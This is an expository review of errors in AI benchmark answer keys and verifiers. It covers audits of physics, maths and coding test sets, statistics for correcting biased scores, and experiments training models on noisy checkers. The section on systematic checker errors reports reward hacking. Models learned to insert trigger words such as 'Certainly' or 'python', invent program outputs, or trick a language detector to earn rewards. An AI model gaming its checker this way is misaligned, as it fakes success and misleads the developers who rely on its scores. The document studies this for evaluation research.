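In *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?*, Ansari, Sun and colleagues (2026), a team mostly from Yale, audited six sets of physics questions. For some sets they checked only questions that a model had failed, and for others they chose questions regardless of how the model had done. Comparing the two groups shows how much this choice affects the share of reference answers found to be wrong.

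In an audit of Humanity's Last Exam (HLE), OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Sol had up to five attempts at each of the 202 text-only physics questions. Physicists then examined the 98 questions it never got right. They attributed 86 of these failures to the question or the reference answer, 4 to the grading program and only 8 to the model. A non-expert could spot one of the wrong reference answers. The question asks for a ratio of the form (1 − cos a)/(1 − cos b), which can't be negative because a cosine is never more than 1. The reference answer was −√2, and the correct answer is 2 − √2.

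Ansari and colleagues dropped the 86 faulty questions and tested the model again on the remaining 116. Its average score rose from 47.3 to 78.7 per cent. But the model had already matched the key on 104 of those 116 during the audit, so its score would have risen even if the physicists had thrown out 86 sound but difficult questions. The rise is therefore poor evidence that the physicists judged the questions correctly. Specific mistakes in the test set, such as the negative ratio, are much better evidence.

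The team did not check the 104 questions that the model had passed. A model can match a wrong key if it makes the same mistake as the person who wrote the key, or if the key was in its training data. Correcting such questions would lower the model's score. An audit that checks only failures misses these corrections and finds only those that raise the score, so the corrected scores are probably somewhat too high.

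For two other sets, the physicists reviewed questions whether or not the model had passed them. They found faults in 30 of the 50 questions in CMT-Benchmark, which covers the theory of solids and liquids, and in 21 of 56 in CritPt, a set of research-level problems. High error rates therefore don't come only from reviewing questions the model failed. Many of these faults were missing assumptions. One CritPt problem is to find the energy of a magnetic system, but it doesn't specify which of two common conventions to use, and the two give energies that differ by a factor of four.

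The last column of the table gives the share of each set that would be faulty if the auditors judged correctly and every item they left out were sound.

| Test set | Items | Which items the auditors reviewed | Judged faulty | Minimum share of the set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 500 | 138 that o3 did not solve consistently | 82 | 16% |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 731 | 286 that an automated filter flagged | 200 or 249 | 27% or 34% |
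| HLE, text-only physics | 202 | 98 that GPT-5.6-Sol always failed | 86 | 43% |
| CritPt | 70 | 56, limited by the experts available | 21 | 30% |
| CMT-Benchmark | 50 | All | 30 | 60% |
| FrontierMath | 350 | All, with AI assistance | 147 | 42% |

OpenAI could have filled the gap by checking 60 problems drawn at random from the 362 in SWE-bench Verified that its audit left out. If its engineers had found no faults in those 60, it could have been 95 per cent confident that the error rate among the 362 was below 5 per cent, or at most about 18 problems. This check would have taken less than half the work of the audit it did carry out.

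### Auditors with a stake in the result

Many of the auditors build AI models or work closely with companies that do, so a faulty answer key is a welcome explanation when those models score low. OpenAI audited two coding sets on which it reports its own models' scores. It also paid for FrontierMath and has exclusive access to part of it. Zhai and colleagues work at Alibaba, which develops the Qwen models, and they scored Qwen models among others.

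There is little sign that this distorted the results. The Qwen model in their main table gained 34.3 points on the revised questions, in the middle of a range from 29.9 to 39.6. OpenAI's second audit discredited a set on which leading models were scoring 80 per cent, which a company would be unlikely to do if it only wanted to excuse failures. Developers' audits are useful because they have thousands of failed attempts to study and can afford to hire six engineers per problem, but someone who doesn't sell models should recheck a sample of the items.

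A harder problem arises when a model helps correct the answer key. This would be like filing down a certified 500 g weight until a kitchen scale reads 500 g. The scale would then pass every later check against that weight, whatever the scale's error.

Reviewers in the audit of HLE's physics questions could have judged some correct reference answers to be wrong. The reviewers, all doctoral students, saw the model's response and a preliminary review written by an AI before deciding where the error was. If the AI review contained a persuasive but wrong argument that the reference answer was mistaken, a student with 30 questions to check might well have agreed. Adding a second student helps less than it seems to, because both read the same AI review.

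However, the students did not simply defer to it. Two of them reviewed 84 of the 98 questions and disagreed on 24, which went to a third reviewer. In 13 of these, one student blamed the question or key and the other blamed the model. Even if the third reviewer had found no fault with the question or key in any of the 24, 62 of the 202 questions (31 per cent) would still count as faulty.

CritPt is more worrying. The auditors worked out their own answers because the official ones are secret. They could use AI tools as long as they verified the results themselves. Judged by the auditors' answers, GPT-5.6-Sol scored 82.6 per cent on the 56 questions in their original wording. Artificial Analysis, an independent model-testing company, had reported only 32.3 per cent on the full set of 70. The 14 missing questions can't explain the gap, since the model would have scored 66 per cent overall even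 if it had failed all of them.

Ansari and colleagues attribute most of the difference to how the official evaluation grades answers. This is plausible, since the grading program for another of their sets gave no credit for P/(3√6) where the key had √6P/18, an equal quantity. But the auditors' answers may also have shifted towards the models' answers, and outsiders can't check this while the official key is secret. Anthropic had experts correct 31 of the CritPt problem statements and reported a score of 88.4 per cent for its own Fable 5.1, but that score is consistent with either explanation.

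Two of the audits included a partial form of blinding, the precaution the NIST team took when it measured G. The CritPt auditors had to outline their own approach before they read any reference solution. In the audit of SWE-Bench Pro, the engineers formed a judgement from the problem, the tests and the original repair before they read the AI analysis. They marked 249 tasks as broken, compared with 200 in the AI-assisted review, so AI help does not seem to have inflated the count in that case.

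Using a model to find suspicious items therefore seems fairly safe, because a person can check each one and discard the false alarms. Letting a model also supply the replacement answer is riskier. For the 135 corrected problems in FrontierMath, it matters a good deal whether the people who worked out the new answers had seen a model's answers first.

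## How reference errors pass into scores and stated confidence

Most people who rely on an AI test see its score but not the audit of its answer key. How much a faulty key changes the score depends on how often the system happens to give the same wrong answers as the key.

### The measured score

Let e be the reference error rate and a the system's true accuracy, meaning the share of sound items it answers correctly. Let m be the chance that it matches the key on a faulty item. The measured score is then

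S = a(1 − e) + m·e.

Suppose a system answers 95 per cent of sound items correctly (a = 0.95), a tenth of the key is wrong (e = 0.10), and the system matches the key's wrong answer on 2 per cent of the faulty items (m = 0.02). The sound items contribute 0.855 to the score and the faulty ones 0.002, so S is 0.857, which is 9.3 points below the true accuracy. The system lost 14.3 points in total, but only 4.5 of them were for its own mistakes.

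Real tests have shown similar proportions. *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?* (2025) reports that cleaning a set of older benchmarks often cut the number of model errors by more than half. On SVAMP, a set of arithmetic word problems, about 75 per cent of the errors were on badly written or mislabelled questions.

Researchers usually attach a 95 per cent interval that reflects the limited number of items. For 300 items, it is ±1.96 × √(0.857 × 0.143 / 300), or about 4 points either way, which gives a range from 81.7 to 89.7. The true accuracy is far outside this range. With 30,000 items from the same source, the interval shrinks to ±0.4 points, but the score stays near 85.7 because the new items are as likely to have wrong reference answers as the old ones. The formula can be rearranged as S = a − e(a − m), where the bias, e(a − m), doesn't depend on the number of items.

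If m is 0.8 instead, the score rises to 0.935, only 1.5 points too low. The system now gets credit for matching most of the key's mistakes, which happens to offset the marks it loses on the rest, but it is no better at the task.

Question format has a large effect on m. On a free-response mathematics problem, a system that makes its own mistake is unlikely to give the same wrong number as the key. On a question with two options, any system that picks the wrong option matches a wrong key. A system may also match a wrong key because it memorised the key or learned from a source that contains the same mistakes.

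Seven models had matched the original key on 8 to 20 per cent of the questions from Humanity's Last Exam (HLE) that Zhai and colleagues later changed. Some of those changes were minor, so the rate for plainly wrong answers is probably lower. Land and Bikel (2026), in *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, found much higher rates among reward models, which developers train to score other models' responses. One reward model, Skywork-Reward V2 Llama 8B, agreed with 78 per cent of the labels that their method had flagged as wrong, compared with 38 per cent for its peers. If a tenth of a test's labels were wrong, that difference would raise the model's score by 4 percentage points relative to its peers. Land and Bikel could not tell whether the model had trained on data that overlapped with the tests or its developers had tuned it too closely to them.

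### An uncertainty budget for a test score

Metrologists list every source of uncertainty in a result and then combine them, usually in quadrature, which means squaring the standard uncertainties, adding them and taking the square root. NIST's guidelines assume that the experimenter has already corrected the result for every significant systematic effect they recognise. The budget then contains the uncertainty of each correction, which is not the same as the size of the effect. For a test score, the correction for a faulty key comes from solving the formula for a:

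a = (S − m·e) / (1 − e).

Suppose reviewers check another 100 items from the same source and find ten faulty. That gives e = 0.10 with a standard uncertainty of 0.03. Suppose also that the system's score varies by 1.2 points from run to run on the same items, and that someone checks 200 of the grading program's marks by hand and finds one right answer rejected and one wrong answer accepted. The net correction for the grader is then zero, with an uncertainty of 0.7 points.

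| Source of uncertainty | Evidence | Standard uncertainty (points) | Effect on corrected accuracy (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choice of items | 300 items | 1.6 | 1.8 |
| Run-to-run variation | Repeated runs; one run scored | 1.2 | 1.3 |
| Grader error | 200 marks checked by hand | 0.7 | 0.8 |
| Reference error rate | 100 further items audited | 3.0 | 3.1 |
| Combined in quadrature | | | 3.9 |

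The corrected accuracy is 95 per cent with a standard uncertainty of 3.9 points, so the 95 per cent interval runs from about 87 per cent to the maximum of 100. This interval is wider than the usual one around 85.7, but it includes the true accuracy. Most of the remaining uncertainty comes from the small audit. Auditing another 300 items would reduce the standard uncertainty to 2.8 points, while adding 900 items to the test would reduce it only to 3.4.

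Grader errors and reference errors should be listed separately because they need different repairs. According to the changelog in Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)*, staff found faults in two problems in January 2026. They could re-mark stored answers to the problem with a faulty grader, but had to run the models again on the one with a faulty problem statement. The tier had 48 private problems, so each was worth about 2 percentage points.

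The same page records a different kind of error: Epoch AI marked problems as wrong when requests to Gemini 3 Pro failed even after at least ten retries. This affected 10 of the 290 private problems in the easier tiers. The model solved 39 per cent of the others, so it would probably have solved about four of the ten. Its published score of 38 per cent was therefore likely a little over 1 point too low. Although that is less than the stated standard error of 3 points, it calls for a correction rather than a slightly wider interval, because failed requests can only lower a score.

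*Guidelines for Expressing the Uncertainty of Measurement Results Containing Uncorrected Bias* (Phillips, Eberhardt and Parry, 1997) explains what goes wrong when engineers add known biases in quadrature, as if they were random. Some had been doing this, and the paper was written for factories where correcting every reading would be too expensive. In the example above, combining the 9.3-point bias with the 4-point interval in quadrature gives 85.7 ± 10.1. Half of that range is below the score, although the bias always makes the score too low. The interval would include the true accuracy about 66 per cent of the time instead of 95. The paper recommends stating the bias with its sign and extending the interval on that side only. Here that gives a range from 85.7 to 99.0, before any allowance for uncertainty in the bias.

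Quadrature also fails when errors are not independent. NIST's full formula adds a covariance term for inputs that tend to be wrong together. Suppose a developer averages scores from two tests, each with 3 points of uncertainty from its answer key. If the keys' errors are unrelated, the average has an uncertainty of 2.1 points. If both tests copied their questions from the same faulty source, the uncertainty is still 3 points. Land and Bikel found that later benchmarks had copied mistakes from the mathematics set GSM8K and the multiple-choice set MMLU-Pro.

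It is also easy to count run-to-run variation twice. The usual formula for a single run gives a standard uncertainty of 2.0 points, which already includes the 1.2 points of run-to-run variation (in the table, 1.6 and 1.2 combine to 2.0). Adding another 1.2 points would make the interval too wide.

The table's weakest assumption may be that m, the rate at which the system matches the key on faulty items, is known. If m were 0.8 instead of 0.02, the same score of 85.7 would imply a true accuracy of 86 per cent, not 95. Auditors can estimate m from the faulty items they find, but only if they examine items the system passed as well as those it failed.

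### Estimating accuracy without a trusted key

An audit needs people who can work out the right answers. Medical statisticians have long had to work without known answers, because many diseases have no perfect test. *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error-Rates Using the EM Algorithm* (Dawid and Skene, 1979) shows how to estimate doctors' error rates and patients' true conditions together. The method first guesses each patient's condition from the doctors' votes. It then calculates how often each doctor departs from those guesses, revises the guesses by giving more weight to the reliable doctors, and repeats until the estimates stop changing much. Statisticians call such methods latent-class analysis because the true category is hidden.

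The simplest version involves three graders answering the same yes-or-no questions. Assume that their errors are independent, that each does better than chance, and that each is equally accurate whether the right answer is yes or no. Call their accuracies p₁, p₂ and p₃. Graders 1 and 2 agree when both are right or both are wrong, so their agreement rate is A₁₂ = p₁p₂ + (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂). This rearranges to

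2A₁₂ − 1 = (2p₁ − 1)(2p₂ − 1).

The other two pairs give similar equations, so there are three equations for three unknowns. Suppose graders 1 and 2 agree on 74 per cent of questions, 1 and 3 on 66 per cent, and 2 and 3 on 62 per cent. The left-hand sides are 0.48, 0.32 and 0.24. Then (2p₁ − 1)² = 0.48 × 0.32 / 0.24 = 0.64, so grader 1 is right 90 per cent of the time. The same method gives 80 per cent for grader 2 and 70 per cent for grader 3, without anyone needing to know the right answers. An answer key can be one of the graders, and the method then estimates its error rate too.

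Hui and Walter (1980) showed in *Estimating the Error Rates of Diagnostic Tests* that two tests are enough to estimate their error rates if doctors use both in two populations with different disease rates. Each population yields four combinations of results, and any three of their shares determine the fourth. The two populations therefore give six observed numbers for six unknowns: the disease rate in each population and two error rates for each test. The error rates must be the same in both populations, and the tests' errors must again be independent.

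The same equations can give wrong accuracies when graders' errors are not independent. Suppose graders 1 and 2 both copy from a textbook that is right 80 per cent of the time, while grader 3 works alone and is right 90 per cent of the time. The copyists always agree with each other, and each agrees with grader 3 on 74 per cent of questions. From these figures, the equations estimate the copyists' accuracy at 100 per cent and grader 3's at only 74, so the most accurate grader is ranked last. The equations fit the data perfectly, so the fit does not reveal the error, and more questions would only make the wrong estimates more precise.

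Language models that learned from overlapping text may behave like the copyists, and so may an answer key. *Same Output, Different Gold* (Kulshreshtha, Dalmia and Mukherji, 2026) studied a benchmark for finding personal information in text, covering six languages. Two annotators had independently labelled almost every text. When they disagreed and nobody adjudicated, the software kept annotator A's version 98.7 per cent of the time, a default that no description of the benchmark mentioned. Treating annotator A, annotator B and the published key as three independent graders would therefore overrate A.

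Experts had relabelled 2,628 of the texts from scratch, so Kulshreshtha and colleagues could measure the effect. They scored each annotator's unchanged work against both the published key and the experts' key, using F1, a measure out of 100 that penalises both missed and wrongly marked passages. A's score fell from 91.6 with the published key to 86.7 with the experts', and B's fell from 88.8 to 86.8. They propose publishing the size of such shifts beside a score, as a "reference-sensitivity band". The scores were for people's work, so the shift for AI models could be larger or smaller.

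Land and Bikel looked for wrong labels with item response theory, which psychologists developed for human exams. They compared the overall ability of 114 models with their answers to each of about 19,000 questions. Stronger models match the answer key more often than weaker ones when a question is sound, but tend to match it less often when the question is mislabelled. To limit shared errors, they left out models whose pattern of right and wrong answers had a correlation of 0.8 or above with another model's. The closest remaining pair still had a correlation of 0.78.

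GPT-5.4 judged 95 per cent of the 200 most suspicious questions with a clear best answer to be mislabelled, compared with 81.5 per cent for GLAD, an older method that estimates the graders' abilities and the questions' difficulty together. GPT-5.4 made these decisions after reading several strong models' judgements. If those models shared a mistake, the method would flag a correct label and GPT-5.4 would probably confirm the flag. The method is a good way to choose questions for human review, but readers should treat the 95 per cent figure with more caution.

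### Epoch AI's 70 per cent argument

On 17 October 2025 Epoch AI argued that less than 70 per cent of FrontierMath was within reach of the models then available. It had run GPT-5 on the 290 private problems in Tiers 1–3. The model solved 29 per cent in a single run and 46 per cent at least once in 32 runs. Each doubling of the runs added less than the one before, so Epoch AI guessed that GPT-5 would never pass 50 per cent. Including every other run it had on file raised the share solved at least once to 57 per cent, and Epoch AI allowed 13 more points for further runs to reach its limit of 70 per cent.

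Epoch AI then allowed 10 per cent for faulty problems, which left 20 per cent out of reach of AI models. The allowance looked cautious because Epoch AI knew of uncorrected errors in only 2 per cent of the problems. But its confidence in its conclusion about the limits of AI models depended on an error rate that came from reviewers who had missed most of the errors.

Repeating the subtraction with the later error rate of 43 per cent, based on the changelog in Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* (2026), gives 100 − 70 − 43, or −13 per cent. The result is impossible because the method assumes that no model would ever match the key on a faulty problem. If the limit of 70 per cent was right, at least 13 per cent of the problems must have been faulty but had keys that some model would eventually match. Even Epoch AI's earlier estimate, that about a third of the problems had fatal errors, gives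 a negative number.

The argument now supports only that between 0 and 30 per cent of the problems were sound but out of reach. If the faults were spread evenly, the figure would be about 17 per cent, close to the original 20. But faults tend to be more common among the items that every model fails. *Hard or Mislabeled?* (Guo, 2026) tested 66 image classifiers on 50,000 ImageNet photographs that people had since relabelled. The original label was wrong for 11.1 per cent of all the photographs, and for 61 per cent of those that every classifier got wrong. If 61 per cent of the unreachable problems in FrontierMath were also faulty, only about 12 per cent of all its problems would be sound but out of reach. This figure is an illustration, since photographs and research mathematics may differ.

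Repeated attempts can't show whether a problem is hard or faulty. To check its limit, Epoch AI gave GPT-5 another 100 attempts at each of ten unsolved problems, and the model solved none. But a model also fails every time if the answer key is wrong and the model never makes the same mistake. Guo saw this with the photographs that all 66 classifiers had missed. Given eight new random crops of each, the classifiers produced the original label only 0.7 per cent of the time.

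The old runs reveal little about the models' ability, because the estimate from the score formula depends on the share of faulty keys that some model would eventually match. With the 70 per cent limit and the error rate of 43 per cent, a share of 30 per cent would mean that the models of October 2025 could have solved every sound problem. If the share was 70 per cent, they could have solved 70 per cent of the sound problems.

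Newer models' scores can't settle the question. Claude Fable 5 scored 87 per cent on the corrected problems in June 2026, but Epoch AI's argument was about the models available eight months earlier. A fair test would give those models the corrected problems and as many attempts as before.

### When rankings survive correction

Many developers use tests mainly to compare models, and a faulty answer key has the same errors for every model. Correcting the key often leaves their order unchanged. Epoch AI found similar rankings on the corrected FrontierMath, with higher scores for all models. In the main table by Zhai and colleagues, correcting HLE raised the scores of all seven models by 8 to 12 points and changed their order only by breaking a tie.

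For two systems, the formula gives

S₁ − S₂ = (1 − e)(a₁ − a₂) + e(m₁ − m₂).

If both systems match wrong answers equally often, the last term is zero and the better system stays ahead, though by slightly less. When e is 0.10, the weaker system ranks first only if its m is higher by more than nine times the gap in accuracy, so a 5-point gap requires an advantage of more than 45 points in m. When 43 per cent of the key is wrong, an advantage of about 7 points is enough to overcome the same gap. Rankings are therefore much less secure on the sets with the worst keys.

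Simulations of label errors can make rankings look more reliable than they are. *XL-SafetyBench* (2026), a safety test covering several countries, flipped the judge's labels at random in 1,000 simulations. The average rank correlation with the original order was between 0.93 and 0.98, but the paper notes that this does not rule out systematic bias. *BigO(Bench)* (2025), a test of whether models can write code that meets set limits on time and memory, notes that corrupted labels can reverse the order of two models only if they change the models' scores by different proportions. In most of its simulations, no more than 3 of 66 pairs changed places. Random flips affect every model in much the same way, so they can't show what happens when one model makes the same mistakes as the answer key.

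*English Word Sense Disambiguation in 2026* (Philippov, Salman and colleagues, 2026) describes a case where this seems to have happened. The task is to decide which dictionary sense a word has in a sentence, such as whether "bank" means a riverside or a financial institution. The paper scores each system's answers to the same 4,861 items against three successive versions of the answer key.

| System | Original key | 2022 correction | 2026 correction |
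|---|---|---|---|
| SANDWiCH | 86.6 | 86.1 | 85.2 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 85.6 | 91.9 | 95.2 |
| GPT-5.5 | 85.4 | 91.8 | 95.6 |
| ConSeC | 81.8 | 84.2 | 84.9 |

SANDWiCH, a specialised system, had the highest score on the original key but scored 10 points below GPT-5.5 on the latest one. Its own score fell by 1.4 points, so it matched about 68 more old answers than new ones. Philippov and colleagues conclude that specialised systems still share some errors with the key, probably because they learned from text with similar labelling mistakes.

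GPT-5.5 helped choose the items that lexicographers reviewed for the 2026 correction, which might have favoured it. But GPT-5.5 was already well ahead on the 2022 key, and Claude Fable 5, which came out after the items had been chosen, gained almost as much from the last correction.

Even a correct ranking doesn't show whether the best system is good enough. If a tenth of the key is wrong, a system that answers every sound item correctly and never matches the key's wrong answers scores 90 per cent. If a hospital required 95 per cent, a system could qualify only by reproducing at least half of the key's mistakes. A faulty key can also hide a dangerous skill, so that a developer wrongly treats a low score as evidence that the model lacks it. On HLE, GPT-5.2 was third before and after the correction, but its score rose from 33 to 43 per cent, enough to cross a threshold of 40.

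Reference errors also distort measurements of how well a system's stated confidence matches its accuracy. A system is well calibrated if the answers it gives with 95 per cent confidence are right 95 per cent of the time. The system in the first example could be perfectly calibrated on sound questions and still appear overconfident by 9 points on the whole test. If its developers lowered its confidence to match the score, it would become underconfident on sound questions. After Zhai and colleagues corrected HLE, the measured calibration error fell by 7 to 10 points for each of the seven models. On the changed questions, GPT-5.2's error fell from 63 to 28. On the full corrected set, the errors still ranged from 32 to 63, so most of the overconfidence measured on HLE was probably real.

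## Experiments with imperfect automatic checkers

Errors in an answer key used only for testing make a model's score wrong, but if developers also train on the key, the errors can change how the model behaves. Audits can miss errors, so some researchers run controlled experiments instead. They take a task they can check accurately, add errors of a known kind to the marks, and compare a model trained on those marks with one trained on the accurate marks.

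### How a wrong mark affects training

These experiments use reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. The verifier gives each of the model's answers to a question a reward of 1 (right) or 0 (wrong), and training makes the answers marked 1 more likely and the others less likely. In a common version called GRPO, the strength of each adjustment depends on the answer's advantage:

A = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation.

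Suppose a model writes eight answers and two are right. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each right answer has an advantage of +1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. If the verifier rejects one of the right answers (a false negative), that answer gets −0.38 and the other right one gets +2.65. Right answers still gain overall, but by less than they should. If the verifier accepts one of the wrong answers (a false positive), all three accepted answers get +1.29, and training reinforces the wrong answer as strongly as the right ones. When all eight answers get the same reward, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the question.

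### Random errors

The simplest experiments flip marks at random. Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, summarise the verifier's quality as J, the share of right answers it accepts minus the share of wrong answers it accepts. A perfect verifier has a J of 1, and one that tosses a coin has a J of 0. In their mathematical model, the probability p of a wrong answer changes at the rate

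dp/dt = −η (J/σ) p²(1 − p)²,

where η is the learning rate and σ the standard deviation of the rewards. Everything except J is positive or zero, so wrong answers become rarer when J is above 0 and more common when it is below.

To test this, Rad and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B, a small language model, to write Python programs. They kept the starting model and the task the same and varied the error rates. As predicted, accuracy on new problems rose when J was positive and fell when it was negative.

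Their theory also predicts that noisy training eventually reaches the same accuracy as clean training, but the runs ended before that happened. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a review of 58 studies, reports a score of 20.8 with clean marks. With J at 0.3, the score was 16.0 when false negatives predominated and 14.6 when false positives did. False positives were somewhat worse at the same J, but the 1.4-point difference was small compared with the 5 or 6 points lost to noise.

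Some models tolerate a lot of random noise. Gupta and Joshi describe experiments by Lv and colleagues in which Qwen2.5-7B was trained with the marks reversed for 40 per cent of the questions. It reached 72.0 per cent on a mathematics test, compared with 75.9 per cent without noise. But Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when only 30 per cent were reversed. At that noise level J was 0.4, which should only have slowed its learning.

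### Errors that a model can learn to trigger

A verifier's systematic errors, unlike its random ones, recur whenever an answer has a particular feature, and a model can learn to produce or avoid that feature.

Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, studied the effect of checker errors using sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756. They trained OLMo3-7B and Qwen3-1.7B-Base for 500 steps, with 256 answers per step. The models started at about 20 per cent accuracy and reached about 90 per cent with an accurate checker. In the main comparison, the team changed only the checker's errors.

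| Error added to the checker | Effect on training |
|---|---|
| Rejects 20% or 50% of right answers at random | Delay |
| Accepts 20% or 50% of wrong answers at random | Delay |
| Rejects right answers that use a common formatting mark | Delay |
| Rejects right answers written in English | Longer delay |
| Accepts wrong answers close enough to the right number | Plateau |
| Accepts any answer containing "Certainly" | Plateau |
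| Accepts any answer containing "python" | Collapse |

A delayed run ends near the accuracy of clean training but takes longer. Gupta and Joshi note one exception, OLMo3-7B, which ended lower when the checker rejected half of the model's right answers. A run that plateaus stops improving too early, and a run that collapses loses accuracy. Gupta and Joshi report final accuracies of 64.3 per cent for "Certainly" and 0.6 per cent for "python", compared with 85.6 per cent for clean training.

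The two words had different effects because the model behaved differently when it used them. With "Certainly", it added the word to working that was mostly sound. Once nearly every answer earned a reward, the model had little left to learn from. With "python", it wrote a program and then invented the program's output. For the sum above, it gave about −33, when the right answer is 79.637.

Egashira and colleagues measured this with conditional advantage, their term for the average advantage that answers containing the trigger would have under an accurate checker. Rewarding a trigger tends to cause a collapse if the trigger is common at the start and its conditional advantage is negative. A plateau is more likely if the conditional advantage is positive. Rare triggers with a negative conditional advantage usually fade before they do harm.

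The models could also learn to avoid false negatives. When the checker rejected everything in English, Qwen learned to answer in Chinese. OLMo learned to repeat certain English words that made the language detector misidentify the language.

The checker's initial error rate was a poor predictor of how well training went. In one test, the team changed the checker that accepted near misses to accept them only on one side of the right number. The changed checker made fewer errors at the start, but training went worse, probably because the rewards pushed the model to guess consistently too high or too low.

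Using an accurate checker on every tenth step turned most plateaus into delays, but preventing a collapse required using it on every second step. Even then, the models usually kept producing the trigger and learned to combine it with correct working.

### Errors in real checkers

Egashira and colleagues invented their triggers, but real checkers make systematic errors too. In *Where the Verifier Fails*, Xin (2026) tested four rule-based checkers on 4,990 reference answers, rewritten in ways that can't change their meaning, such as adding a full stop, so any rejection was an error. The checkers accepted between 53.8 and 95.2 per cent of the rewritten answers. For one checker, spaces and punctuation caused 93 per cent of the failures.

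Xin also tested answers that were wrong by one. Three of the checkers rejected them all. The fourth allowed a relative difference of 0.01 per cent, so its false positive rate was zero when the right number was below 10,000 and 100 per cent when it was 10,000 or more. Its overall rate in this test was 16 per cent, which is not accurate for either range.

False negatives are common in training data. *TinyV* (2025) used language models to re-examine answers that a popular rule-based checker had rejected. It reports that 38.5 per cent of 226,000 rejected answers were right, although the models must have made some mistakes. Correcting false negatives during training raised the final score from 51.8 to 54.5, so the false negatives had reduced the model's accuracy as well as slowing its training.

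Real false positives have sometimes caused much worse failures. Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment in which the verifier was a language model that tended to accept any answer that began like reasoning. By the end, 94 per cent of the trained model's answers were just the words "Thought Process:". By contrast, *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) examined weak unit tests that accepted some faulty programs. The weak tests raised the reward during training by 8.4 points but barely changed accuracy on new problems, and false positives did not increase over 800 steps.

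The evidence therefore suggests that false positives are much more dangerous than false negatives when a model can find a general way to trigger them, but that the two otherwise do similar damage. This supports only part of the usual claim that false negatives waste effort while false positives corrupt training. False negatives can do more than waste effort, because a model can't learn a subject from a checker that rejects every answer in it.

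### Training on a wrong answer key

A wrong entry in an answer key makes the verifier reject the right answer and accept a particular wrong one. Zhu and Kang, whose work Gupta and Joshi review, tested this by replacing reference answers with wrong answers that a model had produced. The trained model's average score on five mathematics tests fell by 1.5 points when 10 per cent of the key was wrong and by 9.8 points when all of it was. A method that corrects for random errors did not help, even when the researchers gave it the true error rate. Some 16.4 per cent of the supposedly wrong answers turned out to be right, because the original key was incomplete or the checker had failed to recognise an equivalent answer.

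Experiments with random noise are a poor guide to how much error a real answer key can contain. A random flip may penalise a right answer once and reward it the next time, whereas an error in the key produces the same wrong mark every time the question comes up. Errors in real keys also tend to be concentrated in the hardest questions, as Guo found with photographs. Qwen2.5-7B's tolerance of 40 per cent random flips is therefore weak evidence about training on a set like the original FrontierMath, where 42 per cent of the problems were faulty.

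Whether the errors follow a pattern probably matters too. A model can't learn a general rule from isolated slips, since it can't tell which questions have wrong answers. But if an answer key always used the wrong convention for an energy, a model could learn that convention and apply it elsewhere. This is an inference from the experiments with triggers, and Zhu and Kang did not test it directly with their replacement answers.

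### When random rewards seem to work

One well-known result seems to contradict this. Shao and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with random rewards that had nothing to do with its answers. J is 0 for such rewards, so the model should have learned nothing. But according to Gupta and Joshi, its score on the mathematics test MATH-500 rose by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 points for accurate rewards. Llama and OLMo models improved little or got worse.

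One explanation for such gains, proposed in *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025), is that the model had seen the test in its training data. Given the first 60 per cent of each MATH-500 problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B could complete 54.6 per cent of the problems, compared with 3.8 per cent for Llama-3.1-8B. On a test that did not overlap with the training data, only accurate rewards gave stable gains.

Another explanation involves clipping, a limit on how far each training step can change the model. Shao and colleagues argued that clipping favours habits the model already has, such as reasoning in code. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) argues that under random rewards clipping mainly changes how varied the model's answers are. The paper used training data that does not appear in the model's listed sources, and presents this as evidence against contamination. But the model could still have memorised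 the test questions.

The dispute is unresolved, but a higher score after training is weak evidence that the checker was accurate. A developer could repeat the training with random rewards and compare the two models on questions written after their training data ended. The problem affects much of this field, since 44 of the 46 training studies that Gupta and Joshi reviewed used a Qwen model.

### Model judges

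Rules work poorly when a right answer can take many forms, so test makers often use a language model as the judge. Ballon, Algaba and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarks Saturate When the Model Gets Smarter Than the Judge*, measured how much the choice of judge matters. They cleaned Omni-MATH, a set of competition problems, and kept 4,181 with exact answers. They then had two judges mark the same answers from five leading models, using Omni-Judge, which Omni-MATH's makers had trained for this purpose, and OpenAI's GPT-5 mini.

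The choice of judge changed the ranking. Gemini 3 Pro came third with 83.4 per cent when Omni-Judge graded the answers and first with 89.9 per cent when GPT-5 mini did. The judges disagreed on 338 of GPT-5's answers, and two mathematicians reviewed 100 of these. After excluding errors in the test, the mathematicians found that Omni-Judge was wrong in 96.4 per cent of the remaining cases.

That figure applies only to disagreements. If the sample was typical, Omni-Judge was wrong on about 270 of GPT-5's 4,181 answers, or 6.5 per cent, plus any answers that both judges marked wrongly. It accepted some wrong answers and rejected some correct ones. The two judges' scores for GPT-5 differ by only about one point, which implies that GPT-5 mini alone accepted about 190 of the disputed answers and Omni-Judge alone accepted about 150. Omni-Judge's errors mostly cancelled out in GPT-5's score but not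 in Gemini's.

A better judge can also follow a wrong reference answer more closely. One problem asks for all pairs of positive integers m and n such that mn − 1 divides m² + n². The reference answer lists four pairs, but there are infinitely many, including 9 and 2, since 17 divides 85. GPT-5 gave the complete answer. GPT-5 mini had instructions to treat the reference answer as correct, so it marked GPT-5's answer wrong. Omni-Judge marked it right, but for a bad reason. Of the 100 disagreements that the mathematicians reviewed, 11 exposed a wrong or incomplete reference answer.

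Judges can also become less reliable as the models they assess improve. Gupta and Joshi cite a study in which a verifier working without reference answers rejected 68 per cent of a weaker model's wrong answers, but only 17 per cent of a stronger model's. Adding more judges has limited benefit because they make many of the same mistakes. In another study they cite, nine leading models provided the equivalent of about two independent votes.

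### Checking solutions to unsolved problems

Solutions to some problems can be checked without an answer key. Finding whole numbers that satisfy a difficult equation may take years, but a program can check them in a moment by substituting them into the equation. Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* describes a set of unsolved research problems of this kind, each with its own checking program.

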